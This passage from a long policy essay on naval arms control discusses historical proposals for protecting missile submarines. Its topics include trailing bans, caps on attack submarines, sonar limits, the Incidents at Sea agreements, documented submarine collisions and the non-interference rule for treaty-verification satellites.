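Under the barrage formula, if warheads arrived an hour after an enemy learned a submarine's exact position, a boat moving at 5 knots would be within 5 miles of that point, and two or three warheads would probably be enough. If the information was a day old, the submarine could be anywhere within 120 miles, and the attacker would need about 900. Delay therefore protects the submarine only if nobody can hack the unit and read the position early, and if the zone is large enough for the boat to use the extra time. Singer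 says that governments would need a thorough study of the verification technology before they could seriously consider negotiating.

Zhao instead proposes a political commitment. The United States would state publicly, or privately if necessary, that strategic ASW against China is not in its interest and that its forces will not conduct it. If that was too much, it could at least acknowledge that China's submarines contribute to stability. China would explain the purpose of its submarine fleet and how it decides how many boats to build. Because the commitment would not depend on geographic boundaries, it would protect submarines wherever they went without giving China a claim to any part of the sea.

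A pledge not to follow missile submarines would be even harder to check than a sanctuary. A submarine caught inside a closed zone has broken the rule whatever its captain intended, but under a pledge the captain could claim to have been following an attack submarine. Zhao doubts that China would help by giving its two kinds of submarine separate operating areas. He suggests smaller steps, such as China promising not to let its attack submarines imitate the sound of missile submarines. The United States could avoid large anti-submarine deployments in the South China Sea when it has no aircraft carriers or other valuable surface ships there to protect. China could observe much of this itself, since ships and patrol aircraft are far easier to detect than submarines.

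## Limits on trailing, sonar networks and attack submarines

A ban on trailing missile submarines would be easier to verify if it covered only trailing with active sonar. A submarine can trail another with passive sonar, by listening for the sounds the other boat makes, or with active sonar, by sending out pulses and timing the echoes. The crew being trailed can hear active sonar but may never notice a passive trailer. In the early 1970s Richard Garwin, who also proposed ocean sanctuaries, suggested a ban on active trailing. In 1982 Hayes assessed that ban along with three other measures that would restrain antisubmarine forces without creating sanctuaries: a cap on attack submarines, a ban on large active sonars fixed to the seabed, and a ban on testing warheads that plunge into the sea and explode at depth.

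### Trailing with active sonar

Garwin wanted to remove the fear that attack submarines might one day trail every missile submarine at sea, ready to fire on the same order. George Rathjens and Jack Ruina, two American arms control scholars, wrote in 1973 that this was the most worrisome way for a whole submarine force to become vulnerable, although they thought it unlikely. The attack submarines would probably begin trailing each missile submarine as it left port or passed through a strait such as Gibraltar, because finding one in the open ocean is much harder.

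Trackers would then have to stay in contact with the submarine. Garwin thought passive sonar would fail at this because sea noise and evasive turns would break contact unless several trackers followed each submarine. Passive tracking also works at longer distances, from which a torpedo might arrive too late to stop the submarine from launching its missiles. Active sonar at very high frequencies, between 100 kilohertz and 1 megahertz, could give a detailed picture of the submarine every few seconds, so a single tracker could keep formation with it. No navy had such a tracker in service by 1982. Hayes thought Garwin underestimated the ways a submarine can escape a tracker. He also doubted that commanders could coordinate the final attack, or that every tracker would sink its target.

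The trailing vessel would be only a few hundred to a few thousand metres away, so the crew ahead would almost certainly notice it. A captain accused of a breach could still claim mistaken identity, but Hayes thought this excuse would not work for long.

The ban would have barely constrained the US Navy. Its submarines relied on stealth, and Hayes compared using active sonar on a covert patrol to sounding a car horn in a tunnel. US submarines, which were better at trailing, could have continued to do it with passive sonar. Soviet submarines had worse passive sonar and quieter targets, so they would probably have needed active sonar to trail anything. Even so, Hayes expected Washington to balk at a Soviet offer, for fear that Moscow would next demand limits on American patrol aircraft and on SOSUS, the seabed listening network.

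### A cap on attack submarines

A government can start trailing overnight despite a promise not to, but it needs years to build the submarines to do so on a large scale. In 1973 Rathjens and the physicist Bernard Feld suggested capping the ratio of each side's attack submarines to the other side's missile submarines. They thought a ratio below one would remove most of the fear of trailing, and that even two or three might be enough.

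The right limit on attack submarines per missile submarine depends on how many it takes to trail one boat. Brian McCue, whose thesis also supplied the sanctuary calculations, assumed three for a passive trail, based on a remark by a Pentagon official, and one for an active trail with Garwin's hypothetical sonar. Assuming the Soviet navy had 75 missile submarines, he concluded that the United States would need about 455 attack submarines to trail them passively, or 142 to trail them actively. More than 300 of the 455 would wait at sea in case the missile submarines in port suddenly sailed. Hayes called the figures somewhat fanciful, since no navy would keep 300 boats waiting for that. But the number of trackers needed per boat still matters a great deal for a treaty, because a limit of two attack submarines per missile submarine would prevent trailing if it takes three, but not if it takes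 one.

Each government could watch the other's shipyards, so neither could have hidden a building programme for long. Agreeing on what to count would have been much harder. The table gives the two fleets as Hayes describes them and applies two possible caps: two attack submarines for each enemy missile submarine, and McCue's stricter proposal of one attack submarine for every two enemy missile submarines.

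| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | 33 | 62 |
| Nuclear-powered attack submarines | 79 | 52 |
| Nuclear-powered cruise-missile submarines | 0 | 47 |
| Diesel attack and cruise-missile submarines | 5 | 160 |
| Nuclear-powered boats allowed at two to one | 124 | 66 |
| Nuclear-powered boats allowed at one to two | 31 | 16 |

The looser cap would have let the US Navy expand its attack submarine force by more than half while making the Soviet navy scrap a third of its 99 nuclear-powered attack and cruise-missile submarines. McCue's version would have cut the American force to 31 over fifteen years. He defined attack submarines as nuclear-powered, so the Soviet Union would have kept 160 diesel submarines, which are well suited to guarding home waters.

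The US Navy also wanted its attack submarines to help form a barrier between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to protect convoys, and to defend aircraft carriers against Soviet cruise-missile submarines. Hayes suspected that the Navy already had too few attack submarines. He added that a formula tying the size of the American attack submarine force to the number of Soviet missile submarines would look like an admission that the force existed to sink them.

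### Large sonars on the seabed

A hunter must find a submarine before trailing it, but a network of large active sonars on the seabed might, in theory, find every submarine at nearly the same time. Garwin described experiments with sonars that sent out several megawatts of sound at a few hundred hertz to try to detect submarines hundreds of kilometres away. He noted that these sonars were expensive, that their noise revealed their position to an attacker, and that every pulse gave the enemy a sample of the signal to imitate or jam.

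Feld and Rathjens expected active sonar networks to face enormous practical difficulties, but they still wanted a ban because an attempt to build one might frighten a rival into building more weapons. Compliance would have been easy to check because installing a network takes extensive engineering work at sea and operating it fills the ocean with sound. Neither navy had deployed one, so neither would have had to dismantle anything.

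The US Navy was again worried about SOSUS, a passive sonar network it used to find submarines that might threaten shipping. Hayes thought the ban missed the system that Soviet planners already feared, since SOSUS was probably one reason they kept their missile submarines in defended waters near home. He also quotes the analyst Joel Wit, who said that by tracking Soviet missile submarines, the United States could deter a surprise attack on its own forces but might also acquire the means to sink those submarines.

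### Two bans on missile tests

A ballistic missile with a plunging warhead could attack a submarine whose position the enemy knew only roughly, as in the barrage calculation for sanctuaries. Of the five measures Hayes considered, including sanctuaries, he thought only a ban on testing these warheads might increase American confidence. The ban would not have weakened convoy defence, which relies on torpedoes and other short-range weapons. The United States had shown no interest in a plunging warhead, and only its 54 Titan II and 450 Minuteman II missiles carried warheads in the megaton range.

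McCue thought the weapon would be more useful to Moscow, which had more warheads and more enemy submarines at sea to aim them at. Hayes answered that the United States was much closer to knowing where its enemy's submarines were, and that a barrage is hopeless without this knowledge. Cheating was possible, and an ordinary warhead exploding at the surface also sends a strong shock wave into the water. He judged the ban's value marginal and would have conceded only a little to get it.

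A related ban, on depressed trajectories, would protect bombers and land-based missiles from attack by submarines. A ballistic missile normally takes the path that needs the least energy, which climbs far above the atmosphere. Over a shorter distance, it can use its spare energy to fly a lower, faster path, known as a depressed trajectory. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that an American Trident II missile on such a path could cover 1,850 kilometres in about 7 minutes instead of 12.5. Analysts usually assumed that American bombers on alert would get into the air 7 to 10 minutes after a submarine launched its missiles, so the faster attack could catch many of them on the ground. The low path makes a missile less accurate, but a parked bomber is easy to destroy. Bases far inland might be out of reach without a faster missile, and an attack on hardened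 silos would require warheads that steer as they descend.

Gronlund and Wright proposed banning both of those developments and setting a minimum peak height for test flights, for example three-quarters of the normal peak for the distance flown. A missile at that limit would still take 85 to 90 per cent of the normal flight time. A useful low-trajectory attack would peak at less than a quarter of the normal height, so a forbidden test would be easy to distinguish from a permitted one. A state could claim that one such flight was a malfunction, but a series of them would be hard to explain, especially if it didn't destroy the missiles when they left their planned course.

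This scheme is weak because existing missiles can fly low with few changes. A state that renounced the ban might need only a short series of tests to make the weapon usable, although it still could not reach every bomber base. The ban on steering warheads would also be harder to negotiate now that several countries are developing hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre by design. A height limit alone would still be worth having, and it would not restrict the ships, aircraft or sonar that protect convoys. The US House of Representatives voted for a ban on low-trajectory tests in 1988, but the US Navy was determined to avoid the limits on anti-submarine warfare that Moscow had wanted in exchange for such a ban in 1978.

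### The Maritime Strategy

The Navy resisted such limits mostly because the same forces protect shipping and hunt missile submarines. A patrol aircraft that can find an attack submarine on its way to a convoy can also find a missile submarine. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, reviewed fifteen years of official American statements and found that officials acknowledged their forces could not reliably tell the two types apart.

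Tritten (1988), in *Withholding & Attacking SSBNs*, argued that equal limits on submarine-hunting technology would hurt NATO more than the Warsaw Pact. NATO planned to reinforce Europe by sea from North America and needed advanced versions of this technology to get its convoys through, while the Warsaw Pact could fight in Europe without depending on vulnerable sea routes.

By then the Navy was openly threatening Soviet missile submarines. In January 1986 its chief, Admiral James Watkins, set out the Maritime Strategy, a war plan for sinking them during a conventional conflict. Watkins argued that this would shift the nuclear balance, make escalation less attractive to Moscow, and help end the war on American terms. According to an essay from the U.S. Naval Institute (1985), attack submarines could enter the Soviet bastions at will.

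The plan existed before it was publicized. *Provocative Plans* (Ball 1991) cites Navy testimony from 1969 that offensive operations in forward areas were a primary assignment of attack submarines. Perse concluded that Soviet planners had strong reasons to expect attacks on their missile submarines throughout the period from 1970 to 1985. The United States denied this intention in a few official statements around 1980, but he thought Moscow probably found the denials implausible. This counts against relying on a pledge alone, such as the one Tong Zhao suggests Washington might give Beijing, because a rival is unlikely to believe that a navy has given up a mission while it keeps the submarines, sensors and training for it.

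The Navy's best argument was still that the threat to Soviet missile submarines would keep Soviet attack submarines at home and away from the convoys. This depended on Soviet commanders not knowing how many American submarines were in their waters and having to assume the worst. Tom Stefanick, in an article for the Federation of American Scientists, estimated that 20 to 30 of the roughly 50 American attack submarines in the Atlantic might go into Soviet waters. They did not have to sink many missile submarines to keep the Soviet attack submarines at home, but the threat had to be believable, and a treaty against hunting missile submarines would have removed it.

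Tritten also defended sinking Soviet missile submarines. NATO could lose as many as 192 warheads with a single American Ohio-class submarine, and Soviet writers had long named such submarines as a main target, so he saw no reason to spare the Soviet ones. Like Linton Brooks, he doubted that such a campaign could destroy a whole submarine force, or that the loss of one submarine would start a nuclear war.

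Some naval officers were less confident. In CIMSEC's *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming*, Rear Admiral Mike McDevitt, who helped put the strategy into practice, called it "strategically dangerous" because of the campaign against missile submarines. A critic in CIMSEC's *1980s Maritime Strategy Series* feared that Moscow would see the sinking of its submarines as the first phase of a nuclear counterforce attack and might use nuclear weapons to warn the United States off.

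Stefanick described how that could happen without anyone in Washington intending it. Torpedoes have trouble tracking targets in shallow water, where sound echoes off the bottom. A Soviet commander who detected an American submarine there might use a nuclear depth charge instead and regard it as a limited act of defence, far from any other country's land. The American president would then have to decide whether to widen a nuclear war. He would have had little control over the events leading up to that point, because the submarines had to set out early in the crisis and could not communicate freely without risking detection. If he recalled them, Moscow might not believe they had left.

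The Navy's case was also contradictory. The Navy expected that Soviet leaders would hold back a fleet, or even stop a war, to save their missile submarines, but would not use nuclear weapons to save them.

NATO could also have defended its convoys at the barrier between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where Soviet submarines would have had to pass through mines and waiting American submarines. This weakens the claim that NATO could protect its shipping only by threatening missile submarines. But the barrier needed many of the same attack submarines and sensors as that threat did, so limiting where those forces could go would have reduced the convoys' protection less than capping their number.

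### Drones and automated listening

Drones that can stay at sea for months would change how quickly a navy could search. Stefanick considered 20 attack submarines searching the shallow Arctic waters where Soviet boats might hide, an area of 800,000 square nautical miles. At the very high search speed of 20 knots they would need nine weeks in poor listening conditions to be 95 per cent sure of detecting their targets, and about two days in good ones. His results fit a standard formula for random search:

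P = 1 − e^(−nvwt / A)

The chance of detecting a given submarine depends on the number of searchers, their speed, the width of the strip each one covers, the time spent and the area searched. In poor conditions each searcher can hear a submarine about 2 miles to either side, so it covers a strip 4 miles wide. At the same detection range, 200 drones moving at 5 knots would reach a 95 per cent chance of detection in about 25 days, and 1,000 drones would reach it in five. Small drones may hear less well than a large submarine, and the newest missile submarines are quieter than those of 1986, but a navy could afford far more drones than submarines.

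Drones could also make active trailing, which means following a submarine with sonar pulses, more attractive. Crews avoid it because the pulses reveal their own position, but this matters much less when the tracker has no crew. Garwin had already imagined a specialised tracker that could travel underwater, on the surface or in the air. A small drone would struggle to keep up, however. Hayes notes that an American missile submarine could gradually outrun a Soviet boat only two knots slower, and a 5-knot drone would lose it almost at once. But submarines can become much louder above 5 to 8 knots, so one that sped away from a drone might reveal itself to several others.

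An attacker that detected one submarine would still have to trail it while finding the others (Arms Control Association 2018). A drone force might have to do this for weeks while losing few contacts, and then hit all the submarines at about the same time.

The older treaty drafts would need rewriting to cover drones. McCue's cap applied only to nuclear-powered vessels able to destroy another submarine, so it would not cover a drone that was unarmed or battery-powered. A cap on drones would be hard to verify because they can be built in a factory, without a shipyard. Garwin's trailing ban would be easier to adapt. It could forbid any vehicle, with or without a crew, from trailing a submarine with active sonar. The submarine's crew would still hear the sonar pulses, although they might not know which country had sent the drone.

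The ban on large active sonars is less useful today by comparison. AI could help most with passive arrays, by picking faint, regular sounds out of the background, and these arrays make no noise that a rival could detect. In 1986, Stefanick expected submarines to grow quieter faster than sonar improved. If software reverses that trend, a ban that covers only active sonars will do little to protect submarines.

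Limiting where sonar arrays are placed might be more useful. States could agree to keep them away from the approaches to missile submarine bases, where a trail is easiest to start, but allow them along the routes that attack submarines take to reach shipping. This could work in the north Atlantic, because the Russian bases on the Kola Peninsula are more than 1,500 miles from the waters around Iceland where NATO would set its barrier. It would be much harder in the South China Sea, where Chinese missile submarines and a large share of the world's merchant ships use the same waters.

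## Rules of conduct at sea and submarine collisions

Navies that refuse to give up trailing or surveillance may still agree to carry them out more safely. The main precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It set rules for encounters between American and Soviet warships and military aircraft on or over the high seas, but did not require either side to give up any ships, weapons or missions.

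In the 1960s, US and Soviet crews bumped each other's ships and flew mock attacks on them. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. That May, a Soviet bomber making close passes over the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The Soviet Union agreed to talks in 1970, and the heads of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

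### How the 1972 agreement works

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes the rules article by article. Ships near each other must stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision. They must not obstruct the other side's formations, or ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship sent to watch another must also keep a safe distance. Crews in sight of each other must use agreed signals. They may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights at its bridge, and pilots may not perform aerobatics overhead. Under the wording quoted in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016), aiming a gun, missile launcher or torpedo tube counts as a simulated attack.

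None of these rules gives a distance in metres. The negotiators settled for general standards of conduct and left open the possibility of returning to fixed distances, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A captain therefore has to judge what is safe, and the other navy can dispute that judgement afterwards.

Disputes go first to the naval attachés in the two capitals and then to a yearly meeting between the navies. Each side also gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the first meeting under the agreement led to a protocol, signed in May 1973, in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships.

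The meetings gave officers a reason to keep talking when their governments barely were. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules eight times around the USS Harlan County, which was watching anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting in Moscow. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that a Pentagon legal adviser argued against it, because the meeting was the place to seek redress and a delay might let Moscow claim that the agreement had lapsed. The Americans went but declined the more lavish entertainment, and their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

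Later crises interrupted contact between the two navies. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* (2015) reported that they met that June for the first time since the Ukraine crisis began in 2014. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records another meeting in May 2021, nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

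According to Pedrozo, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a book by Winkler, gives a total of more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. At 40 a year, the total would have passed 300 in eight years, so the two counts probably use different definitions of an incident. Both depend on crews filing reports, and in 2022 the U.S. Navy told its commands that they were underreporting encounters with Russian forces.

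US-Soviet relations also improved in the early 1970s, which might have reduced incidents anyway. Better evidence comes from John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary and an opponent of naval arms control. He said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the yearly meeting, "those practices stopped". The US Navy had also changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers after Moscow complained.

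### Collisions the rules did not cover

A submarine on the surface has to follow these rules like any other warship. The only rule Pedrozo lists that mentions submerged submarines requires the ships exercising with them to display signals to warn others, but requires nothing of the submarines themselves. According to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry, the United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines. The US Navy was better at trailing, so it had more to lose from such rules.

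On 11 February 1992 the American attack submarine USS Baton Rouge collided with a Russian Sierra-class attack submarine, later named Kostroma, off Murmansk. The US Navy said they collided in international waters, more than 12 miles from shore. Russia draws its boundary from a straight line between headlands, which put the collision inside its territorial waters. American officials said the Russian submarine was surfacing and struck the Baton Rouge from below. The impact dented the Russian submarine's sail (the tower on top of its hull) and left scrapes, dents and two small cuts on the Baton Rouge. Nobody was hurt. Russia repaired its submarine, but the US Navy judged that repairing and refuelling the Baton Rouge would cost too much and retired it in 1995, as The National Interest's *In 1992, a Russian Nuclear Attack Submarine Slammed into an American Sub* recounts.

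Acoustic evidence suggests that the submarine collision off Murmansk was an accident, although some newspapers described it as a chase that went wrong. The Russian analyst Eugene Miasnikov thought a chase unlikely. In *Submarine Collision off Murmansk* (1993), he calculated that the American submarine's passive sonar could have detected the Russian one from only a couple of hundred metres away in those shallow waters, even in a calm sea. Breaking waves there make 10 to 100 times as much background noise as in deep water, and echoes from the surface and seabed blur the direction of a sound. The hull sonar also could not detect anything approaching from behind. His own institute's *Collision of Two U.S. Nuclear Powered Submarines on March 19, 1998* (1998) calls the Murmansk collision a failed attempt to trail, but it offers no new evidence for this.

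The next collision did happen while one submarine was trailing another. On 20 March 1993, USS Grayling was about seven miles behind the Russian missile submarine Novomoskovsk in the Barents Sea when the Russian captain turned back towards port. The Grayling lost contact and sped up to regain it. When its crew heard the Novomoskovsk again, the Russian submarine was 0.6 miles away and heading straight for them, according to The National Interest's *U.S. and Russian Subs Barely Dodged Nuclear Disaster*.

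The Grayling hit the Novomoskovsk's bow. A Russian admiral claimed that a blow 20 yards further back would have made a thermonuclear explosion "inevitable", but a US Navy official called such an explosion physically impossible. The Los Angeles Times' *Russians Call Sub Crash a Near-Disaster* (1993) reported that both navies considered the damage slight. Washington expressed regret without admitting fault. Another Russian admiral complained that the American captain had left without offering help. Miasnikov later described the damage as very heavy and argued, more plausibly than the first admiral, that if the submarines had met 10 to 20 seconds later, the impact could have crushed a missile compartment and started a fire that sank one or both of them. Russia repaired the Novomoskovsk, and the US Navy retired the Grayling.

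Submarines can also collide when neither is looking for the other. In early February 2009, the British missile submarine HMS Vanguard and the French missile submarine Le Triomphant collided in the Atlantic while both were submerged on patrol. France first announced that Le Triomphant had damaged its sonar dome on a submerged object, probably a shipping container. After newspapers reported the collision, the head of the Royal Navy confirmed that the two submarines had touched at very low speed, with no injuries and no danger to nuclear safety. Vanguard returned to Scotland with dents and scrapes. The French defence minister denied that either submarine had been following the other and suggested that the two countries discuss their patrol zones. A harder impact could have disabled all of Britain's nuclear forces then at sea.

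### Russia's proposal for underwater rules

Russia opened talks with the United States on submarine safety in 1993. Vladimir Kozin, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, wrote in The Moscow Times' *Lessons of the Kursk* that the Russian draft would have forbidden either country's submarines to approach the other's vessels. Miasnikov's *Preventing Submarine Collisions* describes a milder plan to set underwater rules of the road and create "zones of safety and confidence" near submarine bases. Each side would have told the other about planned deployments in these zones, which, unlike sanctuaries, would have stayed open to the other side's submarines.

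The US Navy objected that the plan would divide the oceans into open and closed zones. In *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, Lacy (1991) had already explained the American position that lines drawn in the ocean help the weaker naval power more than the stronger one. Inside Defense reported that when Russian diplomats again proposed a submarine agreement at a later round of talks, the Americans declined and renewed a 1994 offer of formal contacts between the two submarine forces.

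Lacy had also suggested that the United States could restrain its own operations without signing an agreement. It did something like this after the Grayling collision. *Submarine incident off Kola Peninsula*, an encyclopedia article, reports that after a briefing for senior officials, American submarines continued to patrol the Barents Sea, but at a much slower pace, with tighter procedures and better training for captains. But Russia had no way to hold the US Navy to these changes, and Miasnikov's institute still counted two or three American attack submarines off the Kola Peninsula in 1998.

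One of them had come within 4 kilometres of a Russian missile submarine the previous December, according to the Russian navy. The Russian submarine was destroying missiles by launching them, as the START I treaty allowed, and American inspectors were watching from a Russian ship nearby. Russian forces tracked the intruder for five hours and tried to contact it. It left only after they dropped explosive grenades into the water.

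### Secrecy and safety under water

A submerged crew relying on passive sonar may have almost no warning of a collision, whereas a surface crew can usually see the other ship or detect it on radar. If two submarines approach head-on at 5 knots each and can hear each other from 200 metres, they have about 39 seconds to react. Active sonar would extend the range to about 2 kilometres and the warning to six and a half minutes, but would reveal the submarine to anyone listening within several kilometres. Miasnikov concluded that submarines cannot reliably operate both covertly and safely in waters where passive detection ranges are this short.

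Quiet submarines are therefore more likely to survive a war, but also to collide with each other in peacetime. If AI improves sonar enough for a pursuing submarine to pick out a missile submarine from several miles away, the pursuer can trail at a safe distance. Collisions will then become rarer, but the missile submarine will be easier to destroy. A fall in collisions would not by itself mean that missile submarines were more likely to survive a war.

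A minimum distance would do little to prevent a collision between submarines that cannot hear each other, as in 2009. It could restrain a crew that has already found its target. It might have required the Grayling to break off its pursuit when it lost contact, instead of speeding towards a submarine whose position it no longer knew. The rule would be almost as hard to verify as a ban on passive trailing, and it would still allow a submarine with good sonar to follow another from just outside the limit.

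Emergency signals would compromise secrecy much less, since a crew in distress wants rescuers to find it. After the Russian submarine Kursk sank in 2000, Kozin wrote that navies had no agreed international signals even for emergencies. An agreement could also require a captain to surface after a collision and offer help, as Russian officers thought the Grayling's captain should have done.

Prompt reporting of collisions would help more in a crisis. After the loss of the Kursk, the head of the Russian navy said he was 80 per cent sure that it had hit another submarine, though he had no concrete evidence and NATO officials denied it. Investigators later blamed an exploding torpedo. If a missile submarine had disappeared during a confrontation, Russian leaders might have suspected the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. A promise to report any collision within hours, through a private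 channel between navies, would give them some reason to wait before responding. The report would reveal where one submarine had been, but could omit the patrol's route and purpose. Governments might still hesitate, because an honest report could mean admitting that a submarine was in waters it should not have entered.

Allies can go further and keep their submarines apart. NATO navies already assign submarines separate areas or depths to prevent collisions, but countries keep the patrol areas of their missile submarines secret even from allies. Britain and France could divide the Atlantic into large areas and take turns using them, so that each would know only which areas to avoid. An enemy that learned the schedule would have a smaller area to search, and by the formula for random search, halving the area halves the time needed for a given chance of detection. Separating submarines by depth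 reveals less, but a submarine may need to leave its assigned depth to communicate or to escape a hunter.

### American and Chinese ships

China and the United States signed a maritime consultation agreement in January 1998. It set up meetings for the two militaries to discuss safety but did not establish rules of conduct like those of 1972. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft near Hainan Island, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Officials discussed the collision at meetings under the agreement that September and December but did not settle whether the United States had a right to fly such missions there.

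The same dispute led to a confrontation at sea in March 2009, when five Chinese vessels surrounded USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship towing a long sonar array of the kind used to listen for submarines. Two of the vessels, both cargo ships, tried to snag the array's cable and then stopped in the Impeccable's path, forcing it to brake to avoid a collision.

Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer who had advised on the 1998 agreement, opposed giving China a version of the 1972 agreement. He argued that China's navy did not deserve equal status, which is much less convincing now that China has three aircraft carriers and more warships than the United States. His better argument was that Chinese civilian agencies did most of the harassing between 2005 and 2009. An agreement between navies would not have covered their crews. A copy of the 1973 protocol would not have covered them either, because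 it protects civilian ships from mock attacks by warships but does not control what civilian ships do.

In 2014 Pacific navies, including those of China and the United States, adopted a code for unplanned encounters at sea. It provides standard phrases and signals, and advises captains not to simulate attacks or shine lights at a ship's bridge. The code is not legally binding, and an official quoted by Naval Technology admitted that it would not stop anyone "intent on causing trouble". That November the two governments signed a memorandum, also non-binding, that applies the code and the ordinary collision regulations to their encounters with each other. They added rules for aircraft in 2015.

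China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. The talks resumed in April 2024, and the two militaries met again in Hawaii in November 2025. The Pentagon's lawyer had advised in 1980 against cancelling meetings as a political protest. Doing so removes a channel of communication when an incident is most dangerous.

Better conduct would not necessarily make Chinese missile submarines safer. If Chinese crews had followed the American and Soviet rules in 2009, the Impeccable could have kept listening undisturbed. gCaptain pointed out that the 2014 code did not settle the argument over American surveillance near China's coast. Beijing can reasonably see such rules as protection for the ships that search for its submarines, so it has less reason to want stronger rules unless they also limit the searching.

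### Uncrewed vessels

The 1972 agreement does not clearly cover drones. Its first article defines a warship as a vessel commanded by a commissioned officer, with a crew under naval discipline, and defines an aircraft as a "manned" military craft. An uncrewed surface vessel might qualify under the separate category of naval auxiliary, but a small underwater drone probably would not. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea, and the US military had to bring the drone down in the water. The agreement's rules on approaching another country's aircraft did not clearly apply, because the drone had no crew.

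The ordinary collision regulations cover a wider range of vessels, but they require a lookout "by sight and hearing", and lawyers disagree about whether cameras and software qualify. They also do little for submerged drones. When China seized a United States underwater drone in 2016, the drone had not hit anything or simulated an attack, and the two countries argued about whether China had any right to take it.

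The navies could extend the rules to drones by drafting another short protocol, like the one of 1973, at a yearly meeting. It could make the state that operates a drone responsible for its behaviour, require surface drones to carry identifying marks and lights, and forbid crews to ram or seize them. It could also require a drone's software to break off an approach if the drone lost contact with the vessel it was following. This last rule would make an accident like the Grayling's less likely, but a drone could still follow a missile submarine from a safe distance for as long as it could hear it.

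## Protecting the satellites that verify treaties and find targets

On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two nuclear agreements that also protected the satellites each country used to watch the other. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) restricted missile defences, and the *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither provided for inspections, so each government had to rely on national technical means (NTM), mainly satellites, to check the other's compliance. If one country had blinded those satellites or hidden its missiles from them, the other could not have verified that the limits were being kept.

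### The rule of non-interference

In each agreement, both sides promised not to interfere with the other's NTM and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The START I treaty repeated the first promise word for word. According to a later US government analysis of that treaty, kept online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the promise means a country may not "destroy, blind, jam" the other's sensors. These include reconnaissance satellites, ships and aircraft that watch missile tests, and ground stations such as the American radar on Shemya Island in Alaska. The promise protects them only while they operate within international law, so it covers a satellite in orbit but not a spy plane in another country's airspace.

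The missile defence treaty also required the Standing Consultative Commission, which handled complaints, to consider cases of unintended interference. A government whose satellite had stopped working could ask about the failure there before treating it as an attack.

From the start, the ban on concealment exempted each country's existing practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could therefore keep the roof, but a new cover over an open dock might be a violation. Six days before the signing, American negotiators formally stressed that the ban was important to them, especially where submarines were fitted out or berthed.

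Article X of New START retained both promises (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Each party undertook "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party" and "not to use concealment measures that impede verification". The article dropped the earlier word "deliberate", which made it harder to excuse a cover by claiming it served another purpose. It still allowed concealment at missile bases and the use of shelters against the weather.

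### What still binds Washington and Moscow

Every nuclear arms treaty that applied the rule to missiles has now ended. The Interim Agreement had a five-year term. The United States left the missile defence treaty on 13 June 2002 (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). START I expired in 2009, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had its own version of the rule, ended in 2019. New START expired after the two countries had used the maximum five-year extension it allowed. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes its expiry as the end of the last binding transparency framework for American and Russian strategic forces.

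A narrower version of the rule probably survives in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and includes a promise not to interfere with NTM. The treaty renews itself every five years unless a party gives notice. But it protects sensors only in their role of checking nuclear tests, so a government that jammed a satellite over a missile base could argue that the treaty did not apply. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose members include China, requires members to consult before an activity in space that might harmfully interfere with another member's peaceful activities, which is a much weaker obligation than a ban.

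The 1972 non-interference rule protects sensors only while they verify compliance with a particular treaty, so it lapses when that treaty's limits do. To restore it, governments would have to agree on something else for the satellites to verify, or promise non-interference independently of any other agreement.

### Counting launchers and targeting them

The rule causes little trouble for missiles in silos, which cannot move. With mobile missiles, however, information that assures compliance may also reveal targets. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* describes this transparency paradox.

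American negotiators first tried to ban land-mobile intercontinental missiles, arguing in 1972 that nobody could verify a limit on them. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans withdrew the proposal. They declared instead that they would regard any deployment as inconsistent with the aims of the Interim Agreement.

By 1991 the Soviet Union had mobile missiles, and START I needed a way to count them without exposing them. According to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, road-mobile launchers had their bases in restricted areas of at most 5 square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each. The launchers could move and hide in the surrounding deployment areas of up to 125,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Greece. The treaty's ban on concealment did not apply at missile bases or in deployment areas.

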